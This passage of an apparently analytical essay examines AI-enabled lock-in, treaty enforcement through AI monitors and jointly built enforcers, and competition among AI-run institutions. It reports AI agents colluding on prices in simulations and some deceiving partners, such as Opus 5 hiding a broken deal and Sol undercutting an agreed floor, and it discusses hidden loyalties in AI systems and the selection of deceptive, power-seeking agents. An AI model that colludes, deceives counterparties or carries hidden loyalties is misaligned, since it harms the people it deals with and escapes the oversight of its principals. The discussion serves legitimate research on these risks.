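| This state complies | 3 | 0 |
| This state cheats | 5 | 1 |

If the two states could make only one choice, both would cheat, and each would get 1 instead of 3. A treaty that lasts changes this, because each state can respond to cheating by ending the treaty for good. A state that cheats for a year gains 2. If the other state catches it, it loses 2 in every later year. With *δ* as the weight a state gives to next year relative to this one, that future loss is worth 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. If the chance of being caught is *d*, cheating does not pay as long as

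*d* ≥ (1 − *δ*)/*δ*.

A detection chance of about 5% a year is enough for a state with a *δ* of 0.95, and about 1% is enough at 0.99. Locked-in states are likely to be very patient, so they look like excellent treaty partners in this version of the game.

But the calculation assumes that cheating brings no lasting advantage. A state that cheated on an AI treaty could grow faster, and if it went undetected for long enough, it might become strong enough to subdue the other. Suppose it would then receive the full 6 a year that the two had shared, but if it were caught first, both would go back to competing and get 1 a year each. A very patient state cares almost entirely about the long run, so it would cheat if its chance of reaching a decisive lead undetected were more than 40%. At 40%, cheating gives an average of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 a year, the same as keeping the treaty.

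The time a cheat needs depends on its growth advantage and on how large a lead counts as decisive. The table shows the yearly chance of detection that would keep the cheat's chance of success at 40%.

| Cheat's growth advantage (points a year) | Years to a 3-fold lead | Detection needed per year | Years to a 10-fold lead | Detection needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 4% | 46 | 2% |
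| 20 | 5.5 | 15% | 11.5 | 8% |
| 69 (doubling every year) | 1.6 | 44% | 3.3 | 24% |

Valuing the future no longer deters rivals from breaking the treaty here, because the gains from cheating also last for ever. Better defences help by increasing the lead a cheat needs. Slower technical progress also helps, which suggests that a treaty would be hardest to keep in the years just after human-level AI arrives and much easier once there is little left to discover.

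The table understates the benefit of cheating, because a rival caught cheating late still keeps its lead. If that lead made the renewed competition worth 1.5 a year to the cheater instead of 1, cheating would be better than complying whenever its chance of success was above a third.

Whether rivals could keep an agreement also depends on what they want. The religious state wants only its own territory. If ruling the world were worth no more to it than being left in peace, it would have no reason to cheat to win. It might still cheat out of fear that its partner was cheating, and the partner would have to be sure that the religious state's goals really were so limited.

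### How AI might enforce a treaty

Shulman proposed joint monitoring teams to raise the chance of detecting violations. Two governments that distrust each other, each staffed by copies of minds it trusts, would both supply members. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering, and the members would inspect the team's sensory feeds together. Each member could alert the outside world to a violation on its own. Other messages would have to be short and public, so that nobody could hide a code in them.

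The teams would also return regularly to a saved state, forgetting what they had seen. A government could then admit monitors to its most secret sites without worrying that they would help the other side plan an attack. Human inspectors pose that risk because they remember what they see. Shulman thought governments could expand the system until it joined many superorganisms into a singleton.

Under this scheme, each side relies on its own copies, so it does not need to understand the other side's AI. But it must trust the machines its copies run on and the cameras that supply their information. A host government could feed the monitors false pictures if it controlled the building, or keep a second data centre elsewhere. The monitors must also be able to recognise a violation, which could be hard if the forbidden work looked like ordinary computing.

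False alarms could also end the treaty. If any one monitor could end it by raising an alarm, and there were a 1% chance of a mistaken alarm each year, the treaty would have only an even chance of lasting 69 years. Requiring several monitors to agree would reduce mistakes, but if monitors from both sides had to agree, the cheating government's own copies could block a true alarm. A milder response, such as suspending the treaty until a second team had checked, would probably work better than ending it.

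*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals could also build an enforcer. Institutions that disagree about values but are willing to compromise would jointly design AI systems to serve the compromise and give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. This would solve the commitment problem, because neither side could break the deal later, even if it grew faster. In the mining province example, the enforcer would make the even split believable.

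This requires much more trust in AI than Shulman's monitors do. Both governments must believe that the system will keep pursuing the compromise, and that the other side's engineers have not hidden a loyalty in it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how one could examine a person with unlimited copies of them. Thousands of interviewers could talk to copies under stress or at ease, keep some in simulated settings for years, and monitor their brains for signs of lying. Each government could independently run similar tests on the enforcer. But a planted loyalty might affect the system's behavior only after a particular input that the other side's testers never thought to try.

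An enforcer strong enough to restrain both governments would be hard to remove if it went wrong. The handover is also dangerous, because each government would have a reason to attack the other before the enforcer was strong enough to prevent it. The governments could reduce this risk by transferring power in small, equal steps.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think reaching agreement would be a significantly larger obstacle to lock-in than the economic costs. They also see a motive to agree, since if AI made wars and shifts of power happen much faster, human leaders might need central enforcement of international agreements just to live out their natural lifespans. Once that enforcement existed, they could perhaps make it last longer at little extra cost.

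Founders who have not yet locked in their institution's goals could also make keeping the treaty one of its final goals, so that its AI staff would comply even when cheating would advance its other goals. An adaptive rival is free to drop any goal, so it would have to fix at least that one permanently to make an equally believable promise. Agreements of this kind would spread lock-in to the institutions that were supposed to check it.

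The other side would still need proof of the staff's goals. The obvious way to provide it is to let the other side examine a copy, but that would carry the same risk as letting spies steal one. A jointly built enforcer avoids this risk because neither side has to reveal its own systems.

### Experiments with AI agents that can collude

Experiments in simulated markets show that current AI agents can limit competition without an enforcer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. After every period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times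 with each of two sets of instructions.

Both sets of instructions led to prices above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated that the agent should protect long-run profit, the firms' combined profit was close to what a monopolist owning both would have earned. Prices were significantly lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

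The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. They usually answered a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. To test this explanation, the researchers reset runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had originally.

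The researchers' demand formula shows why restraint was easy to sustain. Competing firms would charge about 1.47 times their production cost, and a monopolist about 1.92 times. If both firms charged the monopoly price, either could earn about 22% more for one period by undercutting the other. If the other then returned to competitive pricing for good, the firm that undercut would earn about a third less in every later period than it had at the monopoly price. Undercutting would therefore be worthwhile only for a firm that valued the next period at less than about 40% of the current one. Each firm also saw the other's price immediately, whereas a government might not discover a rival's secret AI research for years.

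*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents also split the market between them when deciding how much of several goods to supply.

Restraint has been less reliable when agents could talk to each other and only the winners would avoid shutdown. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, several agents operate machines at the same location. The web page *Andon Labs*, which summarises the company's tests of Anthropic's models, describes a prompt that threatened to shut down agents that underperformed.

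In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in this setting, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.8, formed cartels less often but also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, was the only one of three competitors to propose price collusion in the Arena. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the models were equally inclined to collude.

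The agreements often broke down. In a test published in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Each bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed. This made it the cheapest seller and reduced its margin on each bottle by less than 2%.

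Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 ended a deal with Kimi K3 but didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both competitors undercut it. Opus 5 also offered other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Different incentives probably explain much of the contrast with the pricing experiment. Fish and colleagues told their agents to maximise long-run profit, so both could benefit from high prices. In the Arena, an agent's survival depended on doing better than the others, so a cartel that enriched everyone equally did not help it survive. Competition among states can resemble the Arena, because a state's safety depends on its strength relative to its rivals.

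If AI-run firms in the medical-device industry kept prices high without an explicit agreement, the locked-in firm could cover the extra costs of its inefficiency and survive. Competition authorities would try to prevent this. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, telling companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." States have no authority above them to forbid collusion, but they also have none to enforce their agreements.

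### How far agreement had come by October 2026

Governments have so far agreed to talk about advanced AI, but not to limit it. After Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The next exchange is due by November. The talks could help with the bluffing and miscalculation that Fearon describes, but they do not let either side inspect the other's data centres. For example, one government could explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

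On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Auditors might raise the chance of catching a company that broke its word. But in the treaty example, detection deters cheating only because a party caught cheating loses something, and the accord sets no penalty.

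Earlier that month, Anthropic had promised to embed third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026). These evaluators would be a modest step towards Shulman's monitors, though they would not work for the companies' rivals.

Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). With the payoffs in the treaty example, a patient state would rather race than sign if it expected either a win or a stalemate and put its chance of winning above 40%. Better monitoring would not change this decision, because the state is refusing out of confidence that it will win.

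## Asking what competition would put in the institution's place

Suppose no treaty protects the medical-device firm or the religious state, and competition removes it. Another institution, whose goals may be just as fixed, then takes over the firm's customers or the state's territory. Whether this counts as an escape from lock-in depends on what people wanted to escape. If a tolerant neighbour annexes the religious state, people who objected to its creed are better off, but those who objected to rulers whose goals nobody could revise gain nothing if the neighbour's AI staff will never change their goals either.

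Competition can also remove institutions that people would miss. If a competitor without the device firm's commitment to poor countries drives the firm out of business, a lock-in ends, but those countries pay more for their devices. The competitor can change its goals, but heavy competitive pressure may limit it to goals that keep it in business.

### How rivalry could wear away what people value

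In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom disputes the belief that evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will keep leading somewhere good because it has done so until now. He describes two ways life could become ever more complex and still lose everything people care about.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people copy their minds into computers. These minds find it cheaper to buy skills than to have them, so they hire specialist programs for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for decisions about their personal lives. Programs that follow a common standard work together better, so the market favours them. Minds that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient and lose ground. The result could be a rich and technically advanced economy of modules in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth. Bostrom does not claim this will happen.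 The most efficient minds may turn out to be about as integrated as human ones, but he sees no strong reason to be confident of that.

In the other scenario, minds remain conscious, but the fittest way of life is constant, repetitive work. Humour, art and friendship suited the conditions in which our ancestors evolved but may not suit later ones. They might survive as displays of one's qualities, just as the peacock's tail survives because only a healthy bird can maintain it. Bostrom doubts this, because there are less wasteful ways to prove those qualities. Lenders already look at bank statements more than at expensive watches, and future minds could let an auditor inspect them directly.

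Such pressures are weak today partly because people do not try to have as many descendants as possible. The average woman among the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, had nine children in the mid-twentieth century. Most couples in rich countries have far fewer than they could support. Human children also take many years to grow up. Software needs no time to mature, so minds that could copy themselves freely would soon earn only the subsistence wages that Shulman expected.

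Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to AI agents. Selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI agents could easily fit this description, because companies will give them different goals and limits, and developers will copy the designs that work best. In his illustrative story, companies begin by checking their agents' decisions carefully. After months or years without having to correct one, they drop the checks to save money. They then replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones, and give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose out to their competitors.

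Some companies in the story also loosen the rules. One tells its agents never to break the law, while another tells its agents not to get caught. An agent with the looser rule has all the law-abiding agent's options and some extra ones, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general. Over many rounds, the most successful agents would be deceptive, power-seeking and indifferent to people. A careful developer could not prevent this by building well-behaved agents, because other developers' agents would outcompete them. This might not take long, since several generations of AI could pass in a few minutes.

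A locked-in institution has some protection against this process. Testing, resets and majority votes among copies remove the variation that selection needs, so its own staff should not gradually become more selfish. But these measures do not affect the agents that other organisations use, and the institution still has to compete with them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a similar outcome could arise without deceptive AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains on its rivals, and so does a state that replaces its officials and troops. Both then have less reason to look after people, even if neither intends for them to lose influence. The economic and political effects can also reinforce each other. An industry that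 runs on AI can use its profits to lobby for favourable laws, and a government that collects most of its taxes from that industry depends less on its citizens.

The religious state would at least keep its believers, since its goal is about them. A rival that is free to change its goals might have no such reason to keep anyone.

### Where the argument can fail

Survival of the fitter would defeat human interests only if the things people value are a handicap in the competition and nobody can change the rules to remove that handicap. Some critics think the things people value are not a handicap.

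The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), begins with plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that offers few distinct places to live, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. Organisms have limited energy, so being good at one thing means being worse at another. Each successful species also creates openings for others, and the more common it becomes, the more its competitors gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Weaker powers do something similar when they band together against the strongest.

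A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose institutions devoted to expansion outgrow all others by three percentage points a year while they are rare, but lose one point of that advantage for every 20% of the world's output they acquire, because the others unite against them. Their advantage disappears when they have 60%, and everyone else keeps the remaining 40%. If the advantage stayed at three points, everyone else's share would eventually shrink to almost nothing.

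Millidge also argues that competition produced human values. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, and also anger at cheats, which deters cheating. Other mammals have similar drives. A world of many competing AI systems might develop something like kindness and justice for the same reasons.

One of Bostrom's points weakens this evidence. Even if life almost never became intelligent, anyone able to think about the question would still live on a planet where it had. Likewise, beings who ask whether evolution produces values must already have some, however rarely evolution produces them. The objection is weaker against Millidge's examples from other species, because cooperation evolved independently many times and people could have existed without most of those cases.

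A bigger difficulty is that cooperation benefits agents only under certain conditions. Millidge lists several, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and repeated dealings between agents that remember who cheated. Limited computing power also matters. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot work out every case in which stealing would benefit them, but AI systems might be able to. AI systems might also differ enormously in power, or pursue single goals that leave little to trade. Even if they did cooperate with one another, people could be too weak to be worth including, just as humans cooperate extensively with one another and still keep billions of animals in factory farms.

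One weakness of the argument about looser rules is that extra options help an agent only if others cannot see that it has them. Suppose breaking the law discreetly adds 5% to a supplier's profit on each sale. If customers can inspect suppliers' AI systems, and a supplier willing to break the law loses more than about 4.8% of its sales as a result, an honest supplier earns more. Competition would then reward fixed commitments. The device firm might win hospitals as customers this way, because a rival that can change its goals cannot guarantee that it will be honest in ten years.

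The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the question of who does the work from the question of whose values direct it, which the disempowerment argument can conflate. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the parents' values direct the guard's labour. Carlsmith thinks human workers will almost certainly be uncompetitive in nearly every job once AI is advanced enough, but that does not settle whose values will direct the AI workers. If people still own the AI systems, or control the governments that do, AI labour can serve human ends.

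*The Future of Human Evolution*, however, gives reasons to doubt that property rights would be enough for people to keep that control. Powerful agents with no interest in human flourishing might take other people's property, or get governments to pass laws in their favour. The heirs of humane owners might not share their values. And even if millions of people wanted a humane way of life to survive, each could leave it to the others to pay for it. A locked-in institution with humane goals would solve the problem of heirs and partly solve the funding problem, since its budget for preserving that way of life would not depend on anyone's generosity. It would still need to defend its property, however.

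### The case for keeping rivals

Hanson thinks trying to limit competition is more dangerous than competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he separates two processes that MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, treats together. In the first, one power with stable values might take over the world and forbid deviation. In the second, nobody is in charge, and competition might gradually make the fittest values the most common. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to slow the second process, so that humanity has time to reflect on what it values. Hanson replies that a power able to do this could also impose its own values permanently. He grants that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster under a central regulator.

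Hanson also questions the motive for regulation. He thinks many people support limits on competition because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose, and that they would be locking in present values. MacAskill is less sure that current values are the best and would rely on reflection and debate to improve them, but Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past.

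This defence of competition as the lesser danger does not depend on the results being pleasant. In 2021, Hanson's blog criticised Karnofsky's account of lock-in. Karnofsky summarises the criticism as implying that the population would grow until almost everyone had to work constantly just to survive. He therefore treats unlimited competition as a predictable future, in which the most aggressive and hardest-working beings end up with most of the galaxy. He distinguishes it both from a future that governments fix as they choose and from one that stays truly open. Anyone who dislikes lock-in because it closes off the future has some reason to dislike this kind of competition too.

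The strength of Hanson's case depends largely on how fast competition selects among institutions. At the pace of today's firms and states, a modest handicap would take centuries to become decisive, and people would have time to notice what they were losing, while a central authority with loyal AI staff could lock in its goals in a few years. If AI systems reproduce and change as fast as Hendrycks expects, competition could do irreversible damage before anyone responded, and delay would be worth much less. Hanson also doubts that one power could take over quickly or keep its values stable, so he is less worried than MacAskill about a takeover without regulation.

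MacAskill does value rivalry, and some of his proposals would protect it. He suggests international norms or laws that prevent any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law prevents one company from dominating a market. Hanson quotes MacAskill's "lock-in paradox", that humanity must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. The limit on population would be one of the things locked in.

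A rule of this kind is hard to apply to AI-run states. A locked-in state that reached the limit could split into ten countries that would be rivals only in name, because the AI staff in each would still pursue the original goals. To prevent this, inspectors would need to examine the goals of AI systems in every country, and whoever controlled the inspectors would have the kind of power that Hanson fears.

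Domestic checks face a related problem. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They borrow from federalism and the separation of powers so that each centre can check the others. Such a system might stop a company's AI from quietly taking over public decisions. However, the proposal assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, and they leave authoritarian countries to a separate inquiry. It could help a country avoid becoming like the religious state, but it offers no way to reform one that already exists. It also would not relieve the pressure from foreign competitors that lack such checks.

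MacAskill has since made a similar case for sharing power among the builders of advanced AI. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. He also argued against aiming for a particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could make unseen errors permanent. The argument about coalitions also applies to human-level AI, since members with different aims have a reason to stop one of them from locking in goals for everyone.

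### Restricting some kinds of competition

Carlsmith's position lies between Bostrom's and Hanson's. He distinguishes competition that harms everyone from competition that favours bad values. In an arms race between two governments that would both prefer smaller arsenals, each side loses by its own standards, so each has a reason to negotiate. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier.

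Carlsmith is more worried about values that have an inherent advantage. He imagines rivals against whom the usual reply, strategy-stealing (copying whatever works for ruthless competitors), fails. These "locusts" want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose that burning most of a galaxy's resources would let a spacecraft reach the next galaxy 1% sooner. Locusts would do it, but anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would not. If both set out from the same place and the first to arrive kept each galaxy, the locusts would win every galaxy they raced for. A 1% advantage in a race like this matters far more than a one-point growth gap, which takes centuries to have much effect. No treaty would appeal to the locusts, because they don't mind the waste.

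Less exotic advantages could have the same effect. An actor that refuses to lie, has to protect fragile human bodies, or stops to ask whether its methods are cruel is at a disadvantage against actors without those constraints. Keeping AI systems to their goals also takes resources, which Christiano counted as a handicap for actors who care about those goals. If this handicap were large, competition would favour values that drift, and the winners would be institutions whose future goals nobody could predict.

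Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least against locust-like values. He acknowledges that preventing such values from spreading might mean controlling who may create new AI systems, settle space or build up military power, and that a government with these powers could become a tyranny or stagnate. He also thinks a world of locusts might be less empty than people assume, because locusts would need great intelligence to build spacecraft and defeat rivals, and any sufficiently intelligent mind that models itself may be conscious. But nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious, and consciousness without joy or kindness would preserve little of what most people want from the future.

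Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* proposes a less drastic remedy than a ban. It would change incentives, for example by taxing the most single-minded competitors and subsidising people who live in ways worth preserving. The reinvestment model gives an idea of the cost. Suppose "growers" reinvest 30% of their output, while "hobbyists", who start with a fifth of total output, reinvest only 20% and spend the rest on art, leisure and care. If the government takes 2% of the growers' output and the hobbyists invest what they receive, both groups reinvest 28% of their output, and the hobbyists keep their fifth for as long as the tax lasts. In general, the tax rate that keeps the shares constant is a tenth of the hobbyists' share, so protecting a small humane minority would be cheap.

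The difficulty is foreign competition. A country that levied this tax would grow by 8.4% a year before depreciation, while a neighbour made up entirely of growers would grow by 9%. At those rates, the country's share of world output would fall from 20% to 1% in about 535 years. Bostrom therefore thinks the task needs a singleton, because selection would otherwise reappear at the level of countries. He adds that countries might abandon such a policy early if they could see that they would fall behind. But he acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he does not recommend trying to build one now.

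In 2021 Christiano proposed keeping deliberation, the process of working out what one wants, separate from competition. People's AI systems would gather and defend resources while the people took as long as they needed to reflect and settle disagreements. Nobody would have to adopt a value because it was profitable. This would require AI systems that reliably preserved their owners' influence and left the final choice open. Such systems would have a kind of locked-in goal, to serve whatever their owners eventually decide.

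It could still fail if competition interfered with the deliberation. Rivals might use AI to persuade people of convenient beliefs, or an invasion might force them to decide in a hurry. It would also do little for people who began with no resources for an AI system to defend.

### When every rival has fixed goals

So far the rivals have mostly been free to change. If AI makes goals easy to preserve, successful competitors may preserve theirs too, and then competition can only determine which locked-in institution prevails, as in an industry where every firm is locked in.

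The reinvestment model shows which kind of institution competition favors. Suppose the world contains three kinds, all equally productive. "Comfort" institutions exist to keep their members well off and reinvest 20% of output. "Mixed" institutions reinvest 25%. "Expansion" institutions aim to control as much as possible and reinvest 30%. Expansion institutions start with 1% of world output.

| Years from the start | Comfort (reinvests 20%) | Mixed (reinvests 25%) | Expansion (reinvests 30%) |
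|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 100 | 24% | 69% | 8% |
| 200 | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 30% | 69% |
| 400 | 0.03% | 9% | 91% |

For more than two centuries, the mixed institutions, with their moderate goals, would appear to be winning. The expansion institutions would overtake them later, without any institution changing its goals or needing to conquer another. Without the expansion institutions, the mixed ones would have ended up with nearly everything. The founders determine which goals are represented, and competition then favours the ones that require the most saving.

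Competition does not favor one goal over another if both take the same resources to pursue. If two religious states hold different creeds and reinvest at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same, apart from luck. Which creed has more land depends on history. This supports part of MacAskill's 2025 argument about persistent path-dependence, his term for how contingent choices in one period could shape all later ones. Competition will probably eventually erase today's choices about how much institutions save, but not most of their choices about what they save for. Early choices could therefore matter forever, even if the world never has a single ruler.

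Competition also favours goals that can be postponed. Suppose the device firm gives away 10% of its output every year and reinvests 20%. A second firm has the same productivity and wants to give away as much as possible over all time, so it reinvests 30% and gives nothing for 50 years. If we ignore depreciation, the second firm could then match everything the first had ever given with about four months' output. Competition favours the second firm, but that doesn't help patients who needed a device during those 50 years. Goals about the welfare of people alive now are at a disadvantage because they can't wait, whereas an institution whose goals treat all periods alike can imitate locusts for as long as necessary.

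An institution with patient goals must eventually stop saving and spend its resources to achieve them. It can do this safely if defence is strong enough to protect what it has, or if its rivals have run out of room to grow. Otherwise, every year of spending weakens it against institutions that want expansion for its own sake. A very patient humane institution might then save for its whole existence without ever being able to safely pursue its goals, and outsiders would have trouble telling it apart from the institutions that only want to expand.

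Founders may anticipate all this. Bostrom's point about governments giving up uncompetitive policies before they fall behind also applies to the design of new institutions. Investors and generals who expect fixed goals to face long competition have a reason to choose expansionist goals from the start. Competition could thus shape lock-in before any institution has lost to a rival.

Goals of that kind also leave less room for compromise. Millidge notes that two people usually want many different things and can find something to trade, whereas an AI devoted entirely to paper clips and one devoted entirely to staplers have much less to offer each other. Two expansionist institutions may want the same land and energy. They could still agree to divide them, but only if each could trust the other to stop at the border.
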